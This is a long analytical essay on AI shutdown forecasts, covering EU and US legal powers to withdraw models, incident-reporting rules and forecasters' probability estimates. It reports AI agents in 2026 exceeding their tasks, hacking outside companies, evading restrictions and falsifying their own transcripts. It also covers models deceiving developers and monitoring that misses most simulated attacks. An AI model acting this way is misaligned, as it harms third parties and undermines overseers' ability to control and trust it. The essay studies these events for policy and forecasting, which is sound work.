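Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October revenue rate, 3% would be about $2.4 billion. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

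A case would probably develop in stages. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can then open talks with the developer, which may offer changes that the Commission can make binding. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly one that could do large-scale harm across the EU. The article doesn't repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would want at least as much evidence for this harsher measure, because the developer could challenge it in court.

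The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably had no power to order OpenAI to shut down the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But it could act against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The EU therefore has the most power over models with customers, which are the ones developers are least willing to disable.

If the developer withdrew the model only from the EU, it would keep running elsewhere, so it would count as disabled only on the loose reading. That would change if the developer decided a separate service for Europe wasn't worth the trouble and withdrew the model everywhere.

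### Why American law rarely reaches a shutdown

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to fully shut it down, along with every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions in which it would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them and might give the public a false sense of security.

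SB 1047 would also have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This condition is close to FRI's behaviour test. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, had a similar definition and would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, California's newer and weaker law.

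Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law allows an official to order a model offline. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in under seven minutes at its October rate. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

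The duty to follow a published framework could turn a company's promises into legal obligations, but the company writes the framework and may change it. Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this document is weaker and places no binding limits on the models Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, SB 53 can't enforce even a modest promise about internal models, which are the most likely to be running without safeguards.

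The federal government has gone further, using a law made for another purpose. In June 2026, its export controls led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, so a developer that could check nationality might have kept most of its US customers. Export controls can work very quickly, but whether they shut a model down depends partly on how well the company can identify its users.

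The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, gives no one new power to compel a company to act. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies. These evaluators might notice an incident sooner, but they couldn't order a company to act on it.

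A court might require a shutdown by granting an injunction that makes a developer stop using a model. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A court isn't a regulator in the usual sense, but this shouldn't affect whether the shutdown counts, because FRI counts both voluntary and compelled shutdowns.

Amodei's November proposals would change the law most. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they would let regulators block a model's release, training or use inside the company if they found the risk unacceptable. That would close the gap around unreleased models. The proposals are hard to reconcile with a draft federal bill from Anthropic that had leaked by October. Calvin complained that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely difficult for the federal government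 to block a model. Neither the proposals nor the bill is law, so a forecaster should give them some weight for the years up to 2050 but none for today.

### Which behaviours developers would have to report

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, two days to report such a disruption and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

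California's definition is narrower and mostly requires someone to get hurt. It covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage
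- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the fourth kind, called "deception" in the table, requires no actual harm. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The last column is a judgement about when the Commission could build a case for withdrawal, assuming the model is on the EU market.

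| Behaviour on FRI's list | Report in the EU | Report in California | EU withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a large amount of computing power | If it involves a serious breach or serious harm to property | Only if it involves deception | Possible, if it points to a loss of control |
| Opens or takes over an account or wallet | Only if it causes serious harm | Only after deception or a catastrophe | Unlikely for a single account |
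| Manipulates people | If it seriously harms someone or breaches their rights | If the developer is the target, or someone is hurt | Possible, if it happens on a large scale |
| Infiltrates infrastructure or a factory | If it causes serious disruption or is a serious breach | Only if someone is hurt, or after deception or a catastrophe | Possible |
| Acquires or interferes with weapons | If it causes serious harm | Only if someone is hurt, or after deception or a catastrophe | Possible |
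| Copies itself or evades control | If the weights leave the company or serious harm follows | If it involves deception | Possible |
| Hacks | If the breach is serious | Only if someone is hurt, or after deception or a catastrophe | Possible |

New York's law would treat the behaviors on FRI's list much as California's does. None of them would automatically lead to a shutdown order, and a system could do several of them without anyone having to report it.

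The incidents of 2026 show how narrow California's definition is. The Anthropic and Google models hacked outsiders, and Mythos 5 lied to strangers in the British test. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Unless those models also deceived their developers to escape control, SB 53 did not require the developers to report the incidents.

OpenAI's case is closer, because its agents evaded restrictions and some falsified their own transcripts. The test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that this didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. Reporting the incident would have been better, since the agents had attacked a real company, but OpenAI is the first to judge whether its own incident qualifies.

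### Whether the public would find out

These reports go to governments, which keep most of the contents confidential. The EU's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. A summary stating that one developer had reported a deceptive model wouldn't identify the model or reveal whether anyone had switched it off.

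The EU and California also ask for different information in these reports. The EU asks developers about corrective measures, so the Commission should learn of a shutdown that follows a serious incident. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, all of which a developer could provide without mentioning that it had disabled the model.

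So far, the public has learned more about incidents from victims, journalists and voluntary disclosure than from reporting laws. Hugging Face revealed the July attack, Google spoke only after a newspaper asked, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. A model that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network has no outside victim to report it, and if it also has no customers, nobody outside would notice when it was shut down.

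The public may learn more through stock market rules. Anthropic reported its finding about automated research in a filing to investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic would struggle to withdraw a best-selling model without explaining the lost revenue. It could much more easily withdraw a research prototype without telling anyone.

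One of Amodei's proposals would help here by requiring companies to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). To help resolve the FRI question, the reports would also need to cover unreleased models and include what the developer did with the model and why. Until such a rule exists, a lack of news is fairly good evidence that no developer has withdrawn a popular model over its behaviour, but weak evidence that none has shut down a prototype for the same reason. A secret shutdown could not resolve the question until someone disclosed it.

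## What the forecasts say, and what a shutdown would tell us about the risk

All the known forecasts on the FRI question predate OpenAI's shutdown of its research model on 25 July 2026.

| Source | People | Date | Chance of a yes by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's sceptical superforecasters | 8 | July 2023 | 38% |
| FRI's concerned experts | 5 | 2023 | 54% |
| Manifold | Apparently 8 | May 2025 | 66% |
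| Metaculus | 12 | October 2024 | 70% |

At most 33 people produced these numbers. McCaslin and colleagues average their two groups differently. The experts' figure is an ordinary mean, while the superforecasters' figure is labelled "geometric mean of odds", which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary mean is about 26%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. Part of the gap between 38% and 54% may therefore come from the different averaging methods.

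The superforecasters' answers weren't very stable either. Their average probability for the questions with later deadlines rose from 19% to 28% between the quick first round and the main survey two months later, and the correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.5.

Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold are higher than FRI's, even though the causal title used on those platforms is mostly harder to satisfy than FRI's own wording. Visitors to the platforms may have seen more capable agents by the time they forecast, or people who choose to forecast on AI may expect more from it.

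If the FRI question resolves as yes because of OpenAI's shutdown, as it should, the platforms' forecasts were closer than those of either FRI group. But one event is weak evidence about who forecasts better, since things with a 38% chance happen often. The date is more surprising, because if the superforecasters had thought the event equally likely in every year up to 2050, their 38% would have implied about a 5% chance of a yes in the first three years.

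These percentages are now of little use for the question as originally worded. A fair estimate of the chance that it resolves yes is at least 90%. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the person resolving it would count a reversible quarantine of an unreleased prototype. It is much less certain that a developer will do the same to a model with paying customers.

### Four steps to a shutdown that the public hears about

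A forecast of another shutdown is easier to check when split into four steps. A system does something on FRI's list, the developer notices, the developer tries to disable the system because of it, and the public finds out. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

P(public yes) = P(behaviour) × P(noticed) × P(attempt) × P(reported)

Only Manifold's version of the question requires the last step. The values below are rough guesses for a single incident.

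| Step | Evidence from 2026 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs | About ten models hacked real targets or took resources | 100%, since an incident is the starting point |
| The developer notices | Anthropic missed a January break-in until August, and OpenAI overlooked several signals | 60% |
| It tries to disable the model | OpenAI did so with one model | 10% |
| The public finds out | Victims and journalists revealed some incidents, but a prototype is easy to withdraw quietly | 70% |

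The 10% is based on ten models: the three OpenAI models involved in the July attacks, and seven from other developers that did something on the list to a real machine or person. Only one of the ten is known to have gone out of use because of its behaviour. With so few cases, the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as about 45%. The cases also aren't independent, because Anthropic investigated and responded to its four models together.

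Multiplying the values gives about a 4% chance that any one incident leads to a shutdown the public hears about. That is low, but the question stays open for decades, and one such shutdown is enough for it to resolve yes.

### Many incidents, one yes

If each incident has probability p of leading to a qualifying shutdown, and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one shutdown in n incidents is

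1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% chance per incident, 20 incidents give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

| Chance per incident | 5 incidents | 20 incidents | 50 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

The superforecasters' 38% looks low in this light. If they expected 20 incidents, their forecast implies that only about one in 42 would lead to a shutdown. They may instead have expected very few incidents, which was reasonable in July 2023 but no longer is.

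Assuming that these decisions are independent overstates the chance of a shutdown, because the same few companies make most of them under the same commercial pressure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers shut systems down after 18% of incidents and a 50% chance that they do so after only 2%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one shutdown in 20 incidents falls from 88% to 66%. Ten incidents without a shutdown would suggest that the lower rate is correct, and the next ten would then probably pass without one too.

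For a model with customers, the chance that an incident leads to a shutdown should be lower than 10%, because the only model to go out of use had no customers. At 3% per incident, 30 incidents by 2050 would give a 60% chance of at least one shutdown. Correlation between developers' decisions lowers that figure, but later incidents will probably do more damage than those of 2026, which raises it. A reasonable forecast is about a 60% chance that by 2050 some developer will stop all use of a released model for at least 30 days because it sought power.

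### How much the experts would have learned

Relative risk is a forecaster's probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by their probability before knowing. The experts' average relative risk for the FRI question was 1.4. The whole expert group put extinction by 2100 at 16.8% on average, so a yes would raise this to

16.8% × 1.4 = 23.5%

With the event at 53.6%, the formula given earlier puts the probability after a no at

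(16.8% − 53.6% × 23.5%) / 46.4% = 9.0%

McCaslin and colleagues multiply by 0.6 if the answer is no, which gives about 10%. The figures differ slightly because they average each expert's change instead of calculating the change from the group's averages.

Value of information combines the two changes. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence D between a new probability p and an old probability q is

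D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Moving from 16.8% to 23.5% gives D = 0.0147, and moving from 16.8% to 9.0% gives D = 0.0251. Weighting each by its chance gives

VOI = 0.536 × 0.0147 + 0.464 × 0.0251 = 0.0195

The most that anyone could learn is whether extinction will happen. On this scale, learning that for certain would be worth

−0.168 ln 0.168 − 0.832 ln 0.832 = 0.453

The experts' answer is therefore worth 0.0195/0.453, or about 4.3% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues get 3.00% because they score each expert separately and then average the scores.

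Dividing by the maximum matters most for people who start out nearly certain. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Adeeb, who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million. He can have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%, because a higher chance would put his current estimate above one in a million. His raw score would therefore be tiny even for the best possible question.

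### Why the superforecasters' figures look inconsistent

The superforecasters initially put the risk at 0.25%. Their average relative risk was 2.4, so a shutdown would raise their estimate to about 0.6%. Their average score was 1.59% of the maximum, but applying the same calculation to their group averages gives about 9%, nearly six times the published score.

The most likely explanation is that a few people gave large updates, which pulled up the average relative risk. Across all of FRI's questions with later deadlines, the middle half of the superforecasters' relative risks lay between 1 and 1.5. A relative risk of about 1.6 would produce a score close to the published one. So a typical superforecaster probably thought the event would raise the risk by about half, and "2.4 times" describes few of them.

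By either group's numbers, the answer to the FRI question would remove at most 3% of the uncertainty. It also wouldn't settle the disagreement between the groups. If the answer were yes, the experts would put the risk at 23.5% and the superforecasters at 0.6%, still a 39-fold difference.

The FRI question nevertheless did well against the alternatives. The best of the popular platform questions that the superforecasters rated scored 0.28%. When McCaslin and colleagues simulated redrawing the sample, the FRI question beat the others in 87% of comparisons among the superforecasters' later questions, the highest share in that set. Among the experts, it won 47% of comparisons. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group, so its rank could easily change with a different small group of people.

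A few people's answers can move these averages. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters gave new estimates between February and May 2024, and their average probability of extinction had risen to 0.94%. Five hadn't changed their estimates, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another had gone from 1% to 4.2%. Those two changes moved the average more than a yes on the FRI question was expected to.

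The same survey covered combinations of four events: a shutdown after power-seeking, AI systems locking many people out of some part of life, experts agreeing that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, and AI causing over a million deaths with a feeble response. If all four happened, the superforecasters' estimate would rise 10.7-fold. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its starting value. A shutdown matters more to them as part of a pattern that includes real harm than on its own.

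### Why an expected yes teaches little

When almost everyone already expects an event, its happening can't raise their estimate of the risk much. Since P(U) is at least P(c) × P(U|c), the relative risk, P(U|c)/P(U), can't exceed 1/P(c). That limit is about 1.9 at the experts' forecast of 53.6%, and would be 1.05 at 95%.

Suppose the experts had given the FRI question a 95% chance of resolving yes and still thought that a no would lower their estimate of the risk to 9%. A yes would raise their estimate only from 16.8% to 17.2%. The question's score would drop from 4.3% to 0.3% of the maximum because a no, though as informative as before, would have only a 5% chance of happening.

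This is another reason to avoid the loose reading of "disable". If stopping a few agents counted, a yes would have been nearly certain once companies began running many agents, and forecasters would have learned almost nothing from it.

It also limits what anyone should conclude from OpenAI's shutdown. The experts gave their relative risk of 1.4 in 2023, before models could carry out attacks of this kind. Someone who by June 2026 already thought the event 90% likely could raise their estimate of the risk by a factor of at most 1.11 when it happened. Multiplying today's estimate by 1.4 would count the same evidence twice, because experiments and incidents since 2023 had already made the event more likely.

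The details of the July attack are more informative than a yes resolution alone. Hundreds of agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task and carried on, which should worry people who expected models to stop at that point. OpenAI locked the model away within a week of discovering the break-in, which is mildly reassuring. Someone who found neither surprising has little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

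### Whether a shutdown could lower the risk

When FRI published the study, a reader named Will Aldred questioned the experts' answers. The experts seemed to think extinction was more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. Aldred accepted that a warning shot is a sign that AI is dangerous, but said it could also frighten developers, politicians and the public into taking the danger seriously, which might reduce the risk overall. He didn't think it was obvious which effect was larger.

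FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so readers shouldn't give much weight to any one number. The rest of the reply concerned a neighbouring question, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of banking, voting or other parts of life. Perhaps the experts thought that such an event wouldn't provoke a useful reaction, or that it would be especially hard to recover from. In another FRI study, worried participants, many of them the same people, said that a series of disasters causing many deaths or great damage would *lower* their estimate, mostly for Aldred's reason.

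That second result is the strongest evidence for Aldred's view, because it shows that worried experts expect some shocks to help. It doesn't show that a shutdown would help. Shutting down a prototype may frighten the people who work on AI without many others noticing.

Much of the puzzle disappears once one separates what an event *reveals* from what it *causes*. Relative risk covers both. FRI didn't require its chains of events to be causal, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they were. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

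| | AI is fairly easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 4% | 30% |
| Chance of a shutdown after power-seeking | 30% | 80% |

The overall risk is 17%, and the chance of a shutdown is 55%. A shutdown would be evidence that AI is hard to control, so the risk would rise to 22.9% if one happened and fall to 9.8% if not. These numbers are close to the experts', although they do not yet account for any effects of the shutdown itself.

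Suppose the shutdown also alarms people enough to cut the risk by a quarter. The risk after a shutdown is then 17.2%, still far above the 9.8% without one. The alarm would have to cut the risk by more than 57% to bring it below 9.8%. The experts could therefore agree with Aldred that shutdowns help a good deal and still give a relative risk above 1.

A yes on the FRI question also includes some good news by definition, because a developer has tried to act. Policymakers need to compare what happens when a developer disables a power-seeking system with what happens when it leaves the same system running. FRI's figures don't measure that difference, so the 1.4 is not a reason to keep a dangerous model switched on.

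Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* covers the same link. In May 2026 it put the chance of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people at 45% if an AI system is shut down for power-seeking and 13% if none is. Apparently only two people had traded, and the prices are hard to reconcile. A forecaster's overall probability must lie between the two numbers in a pair, so this pair implies at least 13%. The pair for whether revenue from deep learning keeps doubling is 13% and 5%, which implies at most 13%. Both can hold only if a shutdown is impossible, yet Manifold's question on whether one would happen had stood at 66% a year earlier.

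### Systems that give no warning

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most dangerous systems would give no warning. An AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. It also argues that the damage AI does needn't rise in proportion to its capability, so people may not see the danger growing.

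If this is right, it weakens the link between shutdowns and risk. In the example above, if systems that are hard to control are also good at hiding it, the chance that they are shut down might fall from 80% to 30%. A shutdown would then be equally likely whether or not the systems are hard to control, so it would give no evidence about the risk. If the chance fell to 10%, a shutdown would be good news, because it would suggest that the systems are the kind people can catch.

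Many of the July 2026 agents wrote openly about exceeding their instructions, so they were not good at hiding their behaviour. This doesn't contradict the argument, which concerns far more capable systems, but it does show that dangerous behaviour can appear in systems too weak to conceal it, while developers can still study it. The argument counts most against planning to act only on a clear sign from the most capable system, because that sign may never come and signs from weaker systems are already available.

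### Warnings that people explain away

*Will there be warning shots?* also describes the response to earlier signs as "a collective shrug". In 2010, some people argued that the world would take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025, researchers had seen AIs do both, though only some of the time and in contrived experiments, and little changed. Each slightly better attempt then seems like nothing new.

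A large disaster might not help either, because people can draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the real danger was bad people, and that building better AI quickly was necessary to defend against the next attack.

The website contrasts this with how engineers learn from accidents. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials and to a leaking cooling line, and redesigned the spacecraft. According to the website, AI companies mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, because nobody can work out exactly what went wrong inside it.

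That description was fairer in 2025 than it is now. METR's study of the July attack and Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 were serious investigations of how the models behaved and reasoned. They still fall short of NASA's because they show what an agent wrote before it attacked, but not which part of its training made it willing to attack.

"Collective shrug" is too strong a description of the companies' reaction in 2026, though it fits governments better. Meta, Google and at first Anthropic played down their own incidents, but Anthropic later withdrew its strongest claims and OpenAI disabled a model.

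### How governments reacted in 2026

The US government's most forceful action of the year was the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The government imposed them in response to a jailbreak, before the Hugging Face attack. At that point, nobody had accused either model of acting by itself.

The response to agents that did act on their own was milder. The White House Accord of September did not give any official new power to stop a model, and one congressman's office wrote Anthropic a critical letter. By the end of November, companies had proposed federal legislation, but none had been enacted.

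Before the attack, lawmakers had already approved the reporting laws in California and New York and the European Commission's power to order a withdrawal, so the incidents did not cause these measures either.

One explanation is that officials find misuse easier to understand than loss of control. A person who tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack resembles a familiar kind of criminal, but existing law has no counterpart for a model that attacks a company to learn how its test will be scored. The Hugging Face attack was also a hacking incident, so better security is a natural response. It would have helped, but it doesn't address why the agents were willing to attack.

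A simpler explanation is that little harm was done in July. Nobody died, and the economic damage was small. The worried participants in FRI's other study expected a useful reaction to disasters that killed many people, and the events of 2026 didn't test that expectation.

Preparation probably mattered too. Export controls were ready to use in June, so the government could act within days. It had no equivalent power over an unreleased model that hacks other companies. *Will there be warning shots?* makes a similar point by comparing the responses to COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Researchers had worried about laboratory leaks for years before COVID-19, and many experts thought a leak might have started the pandemic, yet experiments that make viruses more dangerous continued largely unchecked around the world. After the 2001 attacks, the United States toppled the government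 of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them, because some officials already wanted to.

The Iraq example shows that a shock can give people a chance to carry out plans they have already prepared, but those plans may be mistaken. For AI, preparation would mean deciding beforehand who can order a developer to disable a model, on what evidence, and for how long. Amodei's November proposals would cover part of this by letting regulators block a model's use, even inside the company. If these proposals or better ones became law before the next serious incident, officials could act while people were still paying attention.

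The record so far best supports the claim that warnings work only when people have prepared for them. It doesn't refute Aldred's hope, because one summer of incidents with little physical harm is a weak test. But someone who expects shutdowns to reduce the risk by more than half, as the earlier example requires, should be able to point to a stronger political reaction than the one in 2026.

### What a "no" would mean

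A no would be harder to interpret than a yes. OpenAI's shutdown has probably ruled out a no on the original question, but any successor question, such as one about models with customers, could still resolve as no by 2050. That could happen because the systems rarely sought power, because they sought it without anyone noticing, or because developers noticed and kept them running.

The drop in the experts' estimate from 16.8% to about 9% therefore depends on which of these explanations they had in mind. The figures below are invented, but the optimistic mixture gives roughly the experts' answer.

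| Explanation for the no | Risk of extinction if true | Optimistic share | Pessimistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems rarely seek power | 2% | 70% | 40% |
| Nobody notices when they do | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Developers notice and carry on | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| **Overall risk after a no** | | **9.4%** | **17.3%** |

Under the pessimistic mixture, a "no" outcome is not at all reassuring. The incidents of 2026 favour that mixture for the near future, because they showed that models seek power in FRI's sense and that developers usually keep them in use. A "no" would be reassuring only if later models had clearly stopped seeking power.

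Undetected behaviour is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, but developers can measure how often their monitoring misses attacks by staging some and counting how many it catches. Anthropic's monitoring reliably caught only a fifth of the simulated attacks in its test. If a model made five real attacks and the monitoring had a separate 20% chance of catching each, there would be a 33% chance that it caught none. With a 90% detection rate, that chance would be one in 100,000. A year with no reported incidents therefore means little unless the developer also publishes its detection rate.

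Passive developers are easier to identify, provided that incidents become public. If models that customers use keep breaking into other companies and developers take none of them offline, the question will keep resolving no while the evidence of danger grows. A forecaster who looked only at the answer would worry less each year. Anyone following the subject should therefore also track the number of unauthorised acts reported each year, the share that the developers themselves caught, and what happened to each model afterwards.
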